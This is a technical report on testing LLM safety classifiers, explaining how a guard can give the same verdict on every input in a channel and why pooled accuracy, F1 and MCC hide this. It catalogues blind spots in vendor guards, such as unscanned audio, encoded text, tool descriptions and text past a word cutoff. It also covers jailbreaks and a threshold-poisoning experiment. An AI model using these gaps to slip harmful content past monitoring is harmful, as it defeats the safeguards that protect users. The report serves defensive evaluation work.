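# Detecting safety classifiers that give the same verdict on every input in a channel

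## Safety classifiers, input channels and the two kinds of error

Safety classifiers label content as safe or unsafe for another AI system. Companies that deploy large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, use these classifiers to catch requests for things like malware or weapon-making instructions, and to catch answers that provide them. Developers call the classifier a guardrail, a moderation model or a *guard*. The model that the guard protects is the *target model*.

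Target models also learn during training to refuse harmful requests, so a guard is an extra layer, added mostly for practical reasons. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue in *OMNIGUARD* that safety training of the base model takes time and computing power, can weaken the model's reasoning, and has to be redone at great expense whenever someone finds a new vulnerability. A separate guard is easier to replace, but it gives the system a second component that can refuse requests, and users usually can't tell which component refused theirs.

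### From a score to a verdict

A guard can work before the target model, after it, or both. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) separates deciding whether a user's request is unsafe from deciding whether a response is unsafe given that request. The two labels can differ. In an example from the documentation for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), the expected label is "unsafe" for a request for help with stealing money and "safe" for the response that declines it. Conversely, *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in, which a guard that checks only requests cannot catch.

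Many guards compute a score first and a label second. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, turn every moderation task into a yes/no question about a piece of content, for instance whether it promotes violence. Their guard computes one number for "yes" and one for "no", and combines them:

score = e^(yes) / (e^(yes) + e^(no))

The score always lies between 0 and 1. If the two numbers were 2 and 0, the score would be about 0.88. A *threshold* then converts the score into a verdict. Shieldstral's threshold is 0.5, so a score of 0.88 counts as a violation.

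A classifier can use more than one threshold. HaloGuard 2.0 checks a response as the target model writes it, computing a new probability of harm at each token (a word or a fragment of one). It stops the response when one token reaches 0.975, or when two tokens in a row reach 0.70. Lenin and colleagues wanted the first condition because a rule that requires a long run of high scores can never flag a very short harmful answer. They add that the usual summary scores don't reveal this gap, since short harmful answers are rare in most test sets.

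Whoever deploys the guard decides what happens after an "unsafe" verdict. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, study a simple arrangement called the *gate*, which replaces the answer with a fixed refusal when the verdict is "unsafe" and otherwise passes the input to the target model unchanged. Other arrangements are looser, such as OpenAI's moderation service, where the target model generates its answer as normal and the developer receives the scores alongside it, with advice to treat them as signals rather than as an automatic block.

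Some operators route inputs by score: they block the clearly unsafe ones, pass the clearly safe ones and send the rest to human reviewers. This works only if a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, compared the two for several public guards. For every guard, they differed by more than 30 percentage points on average on at least one kind of input unlike its training data.

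### Channels

A *channel* is a route by which content arrives, or the form it takes. Testers can sensibly divide content into channels in more than one way, depending on what they want to find out.

The most obvious way to divide input channels is by modality, such as text, image, audio or video. The same sentence can reach a system as typed characters, as a picture of those characters or as a recording of someone reading them aloud. Channels can also be divided by encoding. Text in a cipher goes through the same input field as ordinary English, but a classifier that handles ordinary English well may have been trained on little enciphered text.

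The third division is by place in an agent's context. An agent is a model that takes actions with tools, such as searching the web or running code. It processes tool outputs, web pages and documents as well as the user's message, and any of these can carry instructions that the user never wrote. Microsoft's Foundry platform offers four checkpoints for agents: the user's input, the agent's call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a developer turns on violence detection for only the user's input and the final output. Violent content in tool calls and responses then goes unscanned, even though the agent has a working guard.

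Some gaps in where safety checks apply can be harder to see. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who chain several agents together, warns that input checks run only for the first agent in the chain and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer. OpenAI's moderation service checks the arguments and outputs of tool calls but not tool names or descriptions.

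These divisions overlap. A screenshot that an agent finds on a web page is an image by modality and a tool output by place, and a guard might handle images and tool outputs well separately but fail on an image inside a tool output. Harm can also depend on a combination of channels. Zhu and colleagues give the example of the text "I want to fly" next to a photograph of a person standing on a rooftop, where neither is alarming alone.

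There is decent evidence that an input's form affects how well a guard works, separately from its content. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 safety cases and rewrote each one in several forms, including a single prompt, a conversation and a log of an agent's actions. They start from the observation that a guard trained on one form often fails on the others, even when the harm is identical. Specialist guards showed this pattern in their tests. For example, one designed to detect policy violations did well on that task but failed on agent logs.

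### Text-only, image-text and omni-modal guards

Guards differ in which modalities they accept. HaloGuard 2.0, released in November 2026, is a text-only guard that takes the user's prompt and the target model's response. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety is an image-text guard that takes a prompt with one optional image and an optional response. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an omni-modal guard that takes text, images, video and audio.

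A developer can place a text-only guard in front of a target model that accepts images. The simplest way for the surrounding software to handle an image is then to leave it out when calling the guard. For speech, the software can instead transcribe the recording and give the transcript to a text guard. This keeps the words but loses tone, urgency and background sound. Similarly, some video guards treat a clip as an unordered set of still frames and miss harm that depends on the order of events.

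A guard that accepts a type of input may not check it for every category of harm. OpenAI's moderation model classifies text and images but not audio, and only six of its thirteen harm categories apply to images. For the other seven, including hate, harassment and advice on illegal acts, the model returns a score of exactly 0 when a developer submits an image without text.

A classifier can also receive an image without making use of it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined an image-text guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and found that almost none of the attention behind the verdict went to the image. Attention is the mechanism by which these models weigh parts of their input, but it is an imperfect guide to what they rely on, so this finding is only suggestive. A direct test is to vary the content of the image and count how many verdicts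 change.

### Counting the errors

Such a count starts from inputs whose correct label the tester already knows. A guard can then go wrong in two ways: it can pass something harmful, which is a false negative, or flag something harmless, which is a false positive. A confusion table sets these errors beside the correct verdicts. Suppose a tester sends a guard 100 harmful and 400 benign inputs, with these invented results:

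| | Guard's verdict: unsafe | Guard's verdict: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful input | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Benign input | 40 (false positives) | 360 (true negatives) | 400 |

Five measures come out of the table.

- *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are correct: (80 + 360) / 500 = 88%.
- *Recall*, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the guard flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
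- The *false positive rate* is the share of benign inputs that the guard flags: 40 / 400 = 10%.
- *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct: 80 / (80 + 40) = 67%.
- *Discrimination* is recall minus the false positive rate: 80% − 10% = 70 percentage points.

Statisticians call discrimination Youden's J. They usually define it as recall plus the true negative rate minus 1, which is equivalent because the true negative rate is 1 minus the false positive rate (here 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7). Discrimination is 100 points for a perfect guard and zero for any guard that flags harmful and benign inputs equally often, such as one that flips a coin, flags everything or flags nothing.

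Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single row of the table, so neither depends on how many harmful and benign inputs the tester included. Discrimination is derived from these two rates, so it doesn't depend on that mix either. Precision and accuracy do. If the same guard received 10,000 live inputs, 100 of them harmful, it would still catch 80 of the harmful ones, but it would also flag 990 of the 9,900 benign ones, and its precision would fall from 67% to about 7%.

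Many papers report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. It is twice the true positives, divided by the sum of twice the true positives and all errors of both kinds. In the example that is 160 / 220, or about 73 on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 can expose a bad channel if a paper reports it separately for each channel. Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested a general-purpose model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, as a guard, and its F1 averaged 77 on text prompts. On UCF-Crime, a collection of crime videos, its F1 was 0.00, although the model accepts video. It correctly flagged none of the harmful clips, or so few that the score rounds to zero.

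All of these figures hold for one threshold. Lowering it makes the guard flag more inputs, so recall and the false positive rate both rise. At a threshold of 0, the guard flags every input, both rates are 100%, and discrimination is zero however good the underlying score. At a threshold above 1, the guard flags nothing, both rates are 0%, and discrimination is again zero. Testers can compare guards fairly by holding one of the rates fixed. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) did this with a small guard that outputs only a label and a larger one that reasons first, and found that the small guard kept far more of its recall under a strict limit on false positives.

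Measuring discrimination also requires harmful and benign inputs that match in form. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard has an accuracy of 0.55 on MM-SafetyBench, an image-text test set. Every request in the set is harmful, so this accuracy is the guard's recall. NVIDIA estimated false positives on three other collections, which it assumed to be entirely safe, and got rates of 3%, 6% and 0.1%. The harmful and safe inputs come from different collections and differ in much besides harmfulness, so the difference of around 50 points between the recall and these rates could partly measure how well the guard distinguishes one style of picture from another.

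### Jailbreaks, encoded requests and attack success rate

Guards also face people who are trying to get past them. A *jailbreak* is an input designed to make a model produce content it would normally refuse, for example by wrapping the request in a fictional scenario. An *encoded request* is a jailbreak in which the attacker disguises the wording itself, with a cipher or by recasting the request as a mathematical problem. It works when the target model can recover the meaning but the guard can't. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models as guards on harmful requests in ciphers and similar codes. Recall was 0.00 for five of them and 1.00 for two. A recall of 0.00 is plainly bad, but 1.00 is harder to interpret, because a guard that flags every coded message, including harmless ones, would also score 1.00.

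Studies of jailbreaks usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that end in a response judged harmful, often by another model. This rate describes the whole system, so a low rate may have little to do with the guard. Zhang and colleagues rendered harmful requests as images and, with no guard in place, measured rates of 6% on one target model and 60% on another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them, because the numbers measure different things or measure them badly.

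A guard can perform well on plain text and still return a constant verdict (the same label for every input) on images, audio or encoded messages. Accuracy pooled across channels can hide this failure. So can the whole system's refusal rate, because the target model may refuse much of what the guard lets through.

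## What a constant verdict is and how it arises

A guard returns a *constant verdict* on a channel when it gives every input in that channel the same label. Write f(x) for the verdict on an input x, and C for the set of all inputs that could arrive through the channel. The verdict is constant on C if there is a single label, "safe" or "unsafe", such that

f(x) = that label, for every x in C.

Here f is the verdict that the rest of the system uses, after any conversion, thresholding or parsing, so it can be constant even when the classifier itself works correctly. C includes inputs that nobody has sent yet.

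A constant verdict always has zero discrimination, because the guard flags either all of the harmful and benign inputs or none of them.

A guard can have zero discrimination without giving a constant verdict. A guard that flips a coin for each input has zero discrimination, and so does one that flags every message with an odd number of characters, assuming that length is unrelated to harm. In a finite test, a constant verdict gives a measured discrimination of exactly zero on any set of inputs, while the coin flip gives zero only on average. With 100 harmful and 100 benign inputs, the coin flip's measured discrimination has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

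The distinction matters mostly because the two faults need different repairs. A constant verdict often has a mechanical cause, such as an image filter that nobody switched on, while a guard whose verdicts vary without tracking harm probably needs better training.

### Hard cases

A guard can often be wrong without giving a constant verdict. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, an open guard from Meta. On a curated collection, it flagged 85% of violations, with a false positive rate of 9%. On AgentDojo, a test suite in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent processes, the figures were 54% and 10%, so the gap between the two rates fell from 76 points to 44. According to the paper, this happened because a guard built around categories of harmful content only partly covers breaches of an agent's policy. Missing nearly half of the attacks is a serious weakness,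 but the guard still flagged attacks much more often than harmless inputs.

A guard can also be biased toward one label without giving it on every input. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added harmless Wikipedia documents to several guards' inputs, as a system that retrieves background material would. Only some verdicts flipped, but the overall shift was toward "safe", which reduced false positives on harmless queries and let more unsafe content through.

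A guard's verdict can be constant even when its score varies, if the score never crosses the threshold. Suppose harmful images score between 0.30 and 0.40, benign images score between 0.05 and 0.20, and the threshold is 0.5. Every verdict is "safe", even though the score separates the two groups perfectly. A threshold of 0.25 would give a discrimination of 100 points, so whether the verdict is constant depends on the guard's settings as well as the guard itself.

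Papers often summarise a score with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so in this example it is a perfect 1 even though the deployed guard catches no harmful images. If every image had received the same score, the AUROC would be 0.5 and no threshold could separate harmful images from benign ones.

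A guard that flags one input in a thousand doesn't meet the definition of a constant verdict, but whether that one flag matters depends on how many of the inputs are harmful. If 500 are harmful, recall is at most 0.2% and discrimination can't exceed 0.2 percentage points. If only one is harmful, the same guard may be perfect. The *modal share*, the share of verdicts with the most frequent label, is 0.999 in both cases, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many inputs are harmful.

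It seems sensible to treat the guard with 0.2% recall as nearly constant and look for the same causes. Many tests couldn't distinguish it from a constant guard, because at its flag rate, 200 inputs would produce no flags about four times in five.

A guard that has labelled every past input "safe" doesn't necessarily have a constant verdict, because the channel's real traffic may all be benign. If a voice line has carried only questions about deliveries for a year, a working guard would produce the same record as one that never received the audio. The definition of a constant verdict covers possible inputs as well as past ones, so a tester needs to find out how the guard would label a harmful recording. The tester can do this with a *positive control*, an input that a working classifier is known to flag. If the guard flags it, the verdict isn't constant.

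A constant verdict can be a deliberate policy rather than a malfunction. An operator with no way to check audio might reject all of it, accepting that benign recordings will be blocked along with harmful ones. The result is a constant "unsafe" verdict with zero discrimination, so reporting it as a classifier with 100% recall on audio would be misleading.

Microsoft's filter for the OpenAI models on Azure can be down or too slow to finish. When that happens, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the request completes without filtering and returns the ordinary success code. An error message in the filter results indicates the failure, but an application that checks only whether the filter blocked something will treat the content as safe.

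The classifier gave no verdict in this case, but the system behaved as if the verdict were "safe". If the failure affects every input in a channel, f is constant there. According to Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult*, Google's guard service, Model Armor, has one field for whether any filter matched and another for whether all, some or none of the filters ran. Developers need both fields because, for example, Model Armor screens images only in its US and EU multi-regions, and an image sent to an unsupported regional endpoint produces a "failure" in the second field. Testers should count errors as a third outcome, separate from both labels.

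When a text-only guard has text recognition software in front of it, the software extracts any writing from an image and passes it to the guard. If t(x) is the extracted text and g is the guard, the verdict is f(x) = g(t(x)). Screenshots of different sentences produce different strings, so the verdict can vary. Photographs without writing all produce the same empty string, so a guard that treats identical strings identically must give them all the same label. A test set made only of screenshots would miss this constant verdict on photographs.

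*Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for text in ciphers. A system called DecipherGuard decodes prompts before classifying them, which corrects much of the guard's weakness on encoded requests. The same reasoning suggests that the guard remains weak on any encoding the decoder can't handle.

A classifier with more than two labels can vary its verdicts and still never use one of the labels. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) studied models that grade whether a jailbreak worked, and treats 0 or 9 "comply" labels beside 180 or 330 "evasive" ones as a warning sign. Overall agreement with the reference labels hid the problem because ordinary refusals were so common. Such a grader doesn't meet the definition of a constant verdict while all its labels are kept. But if software later reduces them to "complied" and "did not comply", a grader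 that never uses the "comply" label becomes constant.

### Content that never reaches the classifier

A constant verdict can arise at any step in processing an input. Software forwards the input and may convert it, the classifier scores it for certain categories, a threshold turns the score into a label, and more software reads the label. If any of these steps produces the same output for every input, the later steps cannot tell the inputs apart.

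The simplest cause is that nobody connected the channel. In Bedrock Guardrails, a guard sold by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the text option is on by default, but developers have to enable the image option themselves, according to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*. When AWS launched the image filter, it warned that if separate systems handle text and images, text describing something harmful might be filtered while an image of something similar passes undetected.

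What a guard scans can also depend on how an application connects to it. According to Google Cloud, Model Armor supports text, documents and images when a developer calls it directly. Through its built-in connections to other Google services, it scans only text, except in Gemini Enterprise, where it also scans documents but not the images inside them.

Direct calls have limits too. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, they don't support audio, video or prompts that combine text with an image, even though people often attach a picture to a question. The service also doesn't decode content in Base64, hexadecimal or ciphertext. Its coverage changes over time. Developers could first select text, images or both when creating a configuration in Google's console in July 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*.

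Software between the application and the guard can also cause a constant verdict. Bifrost, a gateway that can send an application's traffic to Bedrock Guardrails for checking, forwards images only if the operator enables this, and it doesn't forward files or PDF attachments. A team could turn on the image filter at AWS, test it there successfully, and still get the same verdict on every PDF sent through the gateway.

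A control can appear in a guard's configuration without running. Microsoft lets developers apply one set of controls to both models and agents, but some controls still in preview have no effect on agents, including groundedness detection, which checks whether the source material supports an answer. An agent's own set of controls also fully replaces the underlying model's, so a check that a developer configured for the model may not apply when an agent uses that model.

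Other gaps begin partway through an input. When an image contains text, AWS's content filter evaluates only the first 100 words. Model Armor checks only the first 256 web addresses it finds in a prompt or response. Material after the cutoff is in effect a separate channel, because changing it cannot alter the result of that check if the earlier part stays the same. Tests that use short captions or messages with a few links would never reach the cutoff.

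### Categories that do not cover the channel

A classifier can receive content that it doesn't check for the relevant harm. The clearest documented case is OpenAI's moderation model, which returns a score of 0 in seven of its thirteen categories when it receives an image alone. One of these is the "illicit" category, for which OpenAI gives the phrase "how to shoplift" as an example. Any photograph sent without accompanying text would score 0 in that category, even a photograph of that phrase.

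The constant is easy to overlook because it is confined to certain categories. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence, so a tester who sent only violent pictures would reasonably conclude that image moderation works. The response includes a field that lists the input types to which each category's score applies. A developer can use it to tell whether a score of 0 means that the classifier found nothing or that it did not check the input for that category.

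Outside images, the gaps in moderation cover entire input routes. OpenAI's moderation of tool calls skips tool names, descriptions and schemas (the formal specifications of what a tool accepts), so a harmful instruction in a tool's description would go unscored in every category.

Categories can also differ by region. In Northern Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Tokyo, AWS offers image filtering for six categories. In eight other regions, image filtering is in preview and covers four categories, leaving out misconduct and prompt attacks. An application that moves from Frankfurt to London therefore loses those two image checks. AWS's sample code also applies the two categories to text only, so a developer who copies it unchanged gets the narrower image coverage in every region.

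Microsoft's coverage of images is more even for its main categories. It grades hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on four severity levels for both text and images. Its coverage excludes the prompts and outputs of audio models such as the speech recognizer Whisper.

The vendors' documentation gives this picture as of early December 2026:

| Service | Images | Audio and video | Other gaps |
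|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 6 of 13 categories | Audio not classified | Tool names, descriptions and schemas |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Off by default; 4 or 6 categories, depending on region | No images with embedded video | Text in an image after the first 100 words |
| Microsoft's guardrails | 4 main harm categories | Audio models excluded | Tool calls and tool responses, unless configured |
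| Google Model Armor | Direct calls only; one image per request, without text | Neither supported | Encoded content; images inside files |

An entry under "gaps" is good evidence that the guard's verdict doesn't depend on that content. An entry under "Images" is much weaker evidence that the verdict does depend on the images, because a vendor can support a channel even if its classifier performs badly on it.

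### A verdict read in the wrong place

Sometimes the classifier works but the software misreads its verdict. Many guards are language models that write their verdict as text. Instead of generating that text, testers often run the model once and compare the probabilities it assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe" at the position where the verdict should appear. This method is fast and involves no randomness, but it works only if they choose the right position.

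Zhang, Feng and colleagues at first looked for the verdict in the wrong position for one of the two open guards they tested. They read the first position of the output, but this guard produces two line breaks before its verdict, so almost none of the probability there was on either label. They therefore measured a block rate of zero for a guard that, in their words, "blocks almost everything".

Suppose, for example, that at the first position the guard gives a line break a probability of 0.999, "safe" 0.0002 and "unsafe" 0.0001. "Safe" is more probable than "unsafe", so the software records "safe". If "safe" is slightly more probable at this position for every prompt, the software always records "safe", whatever the guard would have written two positions later.

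The usual way of computing a confidence score can hide the mistake of reading the verdict at the wrong position. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, takes the probabilities of each guard's two decision words ("safe" and "unsafe" for some guards, "yes" and "no" for others) and rescales them to sum to 1. This is a reasonable way to compare guards that use different words, but at the wrong position it would turn probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001 into 67% and 33%, which look like a normal verdict.

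Zhang, Feng and colleagues now report the combined probability of the two labels before any rescaling, averaged over each run. A value near 1 means they are reading the verdict in the right place. They treat any other value as a formatting failure and draw no conclusion about the guard. They also found that each label has to include the space before it, because these models encode a word differently when it has a leading space.

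Guards that write out longer answers need a parser, software that finds the verdict in the text. *SentGuard* (2026) presents a guard that checks a response after each sentence and can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain". Its parser looks for the label inside a designated pair of tags. If it finds no label there, it searches the first line for keywords.

SentGuard's strict setting counts an "uncertain" answer as "unsafe", and its loose setting counts it as "safe". If a guard with this design answered "uncertain" to every input in a channel, its verdict would always be "unsafe" under the strict setting and always "safe" under the loose one, even though its raw answers were the same. A tester should therefore keep the raw answers as well as the converted verdicts.

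### A threshold that stops fitting

A score can be read correctly and still fall on the same side of the threshold for every input. An update to the model that produces the score might cause this. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how far such updates move a guard's error rates.

The guards in their study are *probes*, small classifiers that compute a score from a language model's internal activations. They trained each probe on one version of a model and set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. Then they replaced the model with a later version and kept the same probe and threshold. They tested 16 updates between publicly released models, using two datasets for two of the updates, for a total of 18 cases. They called it "failing closed" when a guard's false positive rate at least doubled, and "failing open"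 when it fell by half or more.

Ten of the 18 cases failed closed, one failed open and seven stayed within the limits. In the first phase of the study, which mainly covered updates from a base model to its instruction-following version, eight of nine cases failed closed. In the second phase, which covered later updates to models that were mostly instruction-tuned already, three of nine failed. The phases also differed in how the prompts were formatted, so Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference in failure rates to the type of update.

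In the worst case, an update of the open model Mistral-7B, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% and recall rose from about 40% to 79%. Discrimination (recall minus the false positive rate) therefore improved from roughly 39 points to 64, even though the guard blocked 15 times as many harmless prompts. This is a good reason to report both rates alongside discrimination.

The case that failed open was an update between two instruction-following versions of the same model. Recall dropped from 74% to 37%, and false positives fell by about 95%.

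The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 cases, because the harmful prompts still tended to score above the benign ones. Adding the same amount to every score keeps the scores in the same order but can move many of them across a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim found that this kind of shift and a change in the scores' spread explained most of the change in the false positive rate. Using only the new mean and standard deviation of the benign scores, they reproduced that change to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 cases from the second phase.

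None of these updates produced a constant verdict, which would require the scores to move much further, until all of them lay on the same side of the threshold. The researchers also used probes they had built themselves and made no claim about any deployed product. The study does show that ordinary updates can move scores a long way relative to a fixed threshold, and that a check based on ranking does not detect the shift. OpenAI similarly warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model, so policies that rely on particular scores may need recalibrating.

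The standard repair is to run stored benign prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold from their scores. In the first phase, this brought the false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The repair needs no new labels, but it does need a clean set of prompts. Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 stored prompts with the harmful prompts that scored highest. The threshold can flag only 1% of the set, or ten prompts, and the planted prompts accounted for all ten, so the new threshold was higher than every benign prompt's score. This brought the guard much closer to a constant verdict. It flagged between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 35% to 72% with a clean set.

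Thresholds might fail in a similar way across channels, even without an update. If a guard's scores for images run lower than its scores for text, a threshold chosen on text could pass every image. AWS applies one filter strength to text and images when a developer enables both. This works if the two sets of scores are comparable, which a developer can check by comparing flag rates on matched text and images.

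### A guard that reacts to form alone

The last cause is what the classifier learned. If most of the enciphered messages in its training data were attacks, labelling every enciphered message "unsafe" would have worked well during training, but the classifier would also give harmless ones that label. Zhang, Feng and colleagues cite evidence that guards pick up surface cues, including a study in which signs of a refusal in a response flipped the verdict although the harmful content was unchanged. However, they found little evidence that either guard they tested responds purely to the presence of an encoding.

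A guard can return "safe" on every input when it can't extract the content, as when a text-only guard receives only an image's caption. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* suggests, as one of two explanations for the drift toward "safe", that guards default to that label when added material makes them uncertain. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, unfamiliar formats could plausibly have the same effect.

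The verdicts alone don't show whether a guard failed to recover the content or recovered it and returned "safe" anyway. Zhang, Feng and colleagues try to distinguish the two failures, which need different repairs, by looking for the harmful content in the guard's internal activations. More training on correct verdicts can help a guard that already represents the content but does little for one that doesn't.

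## Why overall accuracy hides a constant verdict, and what to report for each channel

A guard's overall accuracy is an average over its channels, in which each channel counts in proportion to its traffic. Suppose channel c receives n_c inputs and the guard labels a share a_c of them correctly. It then makes n_c × a_c correct verdicts in that channel, so across all channels

pooled accuracy = (sum of n_c × a_c) / (sum of n_c) = sum of w_c × a_c,

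where w_c is the channel's share of all inputs. A channel with a tenth of the traffic can therefore move the pooled figure by at most ten percentage points, even if every verdict in it goes from right to wrong.

A constant "safe" verdict usually lowers overall accuracy by much less than that. Its accuracy equals the share of benign inputs in the channel, and in most channels most inputs are benign.

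Suppose a guard receives 9,000 text inputs and 1,000 images, and one in ten of each is harmful. On text, it has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It labels every image "safe". On text it catches 855 of the 900 harmful inputs and passes 7,695 of the 8,100 benign ones, so 8,550 of its 9,000 verdicts are correct, or 95%. On images it is right about the 900 benign ones and wrong about the 100 harmful ones, so its accuracy is 90%. The pooled accuracy is

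0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 90% = 94.5%.

Overall accuracy is only half a point below the accuracy on text alone, and few people would investigate such a small drop. But the classifier lets through 100 harmful images, compared with 45 harmful text inputs, even though text has nine times the traffic.

Pooling the channels even improves the guard's false positive rate, which falls from 5% on text to 405 / 9,000 = 4.5% overall because the guard never flags a benign image. Precision stays at 68% because the images add no true or false positives.

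Pooled recall does fall, from 95% to 85.5%, but the drop is hard to interpret because a guard that missed about one in seven harmful inputs in each channel would produce the same figure. The drop also gets smaller as the channel's share of traffic falls. If images made up 1% of inputs instead of 10%, pooled recall would still be about 94%.

Often, fewer than one input in ten is harmful. If only one image in 100 were harmful, the guard's accuracy on images would be 99%, and its pooled accuracy would rise to 95.4%. Replacing the constant verdict with a check that worked as well on images as on text would lower the pooled accuracy to 95%.

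Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) found a real case outside safety in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*. They compressed a small language model and tested it on 29 benchmarks. On each of three tasks with two possible answers, the compressed model gave the same answer to every question but still scored between 63% and 70%, because that answer was correct more often than the other. The original model had exactly the same accuracy on each of these tasks, so comparing accuracy alone would have suggested that compression did no damage there.

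### A good F1 for flagging everything

A constant "unsafe" verdict can also score well, particularly on F1, which combines precision and recall. A guard that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of harmful inputs in the test set. Its F1 is therefore 2p / (1 + p).

About 78% of the samples in Omni-UBench, the benchmark from Wang and colleagues, are unsafe. On 1,000 inputs with that mix, a guard that always says "unsafe" would have 780 true positives, 220 false positives and no false negatives, so its F1 would be (2 × 780) / (2 × 780 + 220), or about 0.88. Its F1 would be 0.67 if half the inputs were unsafe and 0.18 if a tenth were.

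Wang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by scoring each data source, and harmless questions, separately. One small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, scored 80.3 out of 100 for safety but only 34.5 on harmless questions. They conclude that a high safety score can come from indiscriminate flagging.

F1 can also mislead when the verdict is nearly constant. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, give a medical example with 91 sick patients and 9 healthy people. The classifier labels 99 of the 100 "sick", and the one person it labels "healthy" is sick. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, although it identified none of the healthy people. True negatives don't appear in the formula for F1, so a classifier can have none and still score well.

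Choosing a threshold to maximise F1 can even create a constant verdict. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, consider a classifier that gives every input the same score, as a guard might do in a channel it can't read. Suppose that a of the n inputs are harmful and that a tester flags c of them, chosen blindly. On average, c × a/n of the flags will be correct, so

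expected F1 = 2c(a/n) / (a + c).

This expression increases with c, so flagging all n inputs gives the best expected F1, however rare the harmful ones are. A team that chooses each channel's threshold to maximize F1 could therefore block every input in a channel where its guard cannot tell harmful inputs from harmless ones.

### How each summary treats a constant verdict

The following values apply within a single channel that contains both harmful and benign inputs, where p is again the harmful share.

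| Measure | Always "safe" | Always "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 − p | p |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | Undefined (0/0) | p |
| F1 | 0 | 2p / (1 + p) |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | Undefined (0/0) | Undefined (0/0) |
| Area under the ROC curve | Depends on the scores | Depends on the scores |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and the true negative rate. *Computing the posterior balanced accuracy* (2010), a software package on the MathWorks site, recommends it because ordinary accuracy overstates performance when a biased classifier is tested on an unbalanced test set. Discrimination equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the two measures carry the same information.

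Both measures expose a constant verdict, but only if the tester calculates them separately for each channel. In the example with text and images, pooled balanced accuracy is 90.5% and pooled discrimination is 81 points, which would look respectable in most published comparisons.

The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the correlation between the true labels and the verdicts. It runs from −1 to 1. With TP and FP for true and false positives, and TN and FN for true and false negatives, its formula is

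MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

If the guard never flags anything, TP and FP are both 0, so the numerator and the denominator are 0 too. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) rearranges the formula in a way that makes the problem easier to see. In this report's terms, the result is

MCC = √((harmful × benign) / (flagged × passed)) × discrimination,

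where each word stands for a number of inputs. A constant verdict makes either "flagged" or "passed" zero, so the square root involves a division by zero, while discrimination is itself zero.

Researchers handle this case in different ways. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) leaves the MCC undefined, while *A unifying view for performance measures in multi-class prediction* (2010) sets it to 0 when a classifier puts every sample in one class. Chicco and Jurman also get 0, by replacing the empty cells with a tiny number and letting that number shrink toward 0. Using 0 is reasonable, but a coin toss also has an expected MCC of 0, so someone who sees only a printed 0 can't tell whether the guard's verdicts were random or never varied.

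The conventions can be more misleading when a test set has no harmful inputs. If a tester sends only benign images and the guard labels them all "safe", three of the four confusion counts are zero. Chicco and Jurman set the MCC to 1 in that case and suggest setting F1 to 1 too, so a guard that labels every image "safe" without processing it would get a perfect score on both.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, has a similar problem because it is undefined when a guard flags nothing. Reporting it as 0 makes it look as if the guard raised flags and all of them were wrong. For measures where lower is better, such as the false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong), replacing an undefined value with 0 makes the guard look perfect. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) warns that this can make it attractive for a classifier to always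 predict one label. It proposes giving undefined cases a value that always counts against the classifier. In a table for human readers, "undefined: no flags" is clearer.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on the decision threshold, so it can be perfect even when every verdict is "safe". Chicco and Jurman recommend such measures only when no threshold is available. A deployed guard always has one, so the AUROC is mainly useful for checking whether a different threshold would help.

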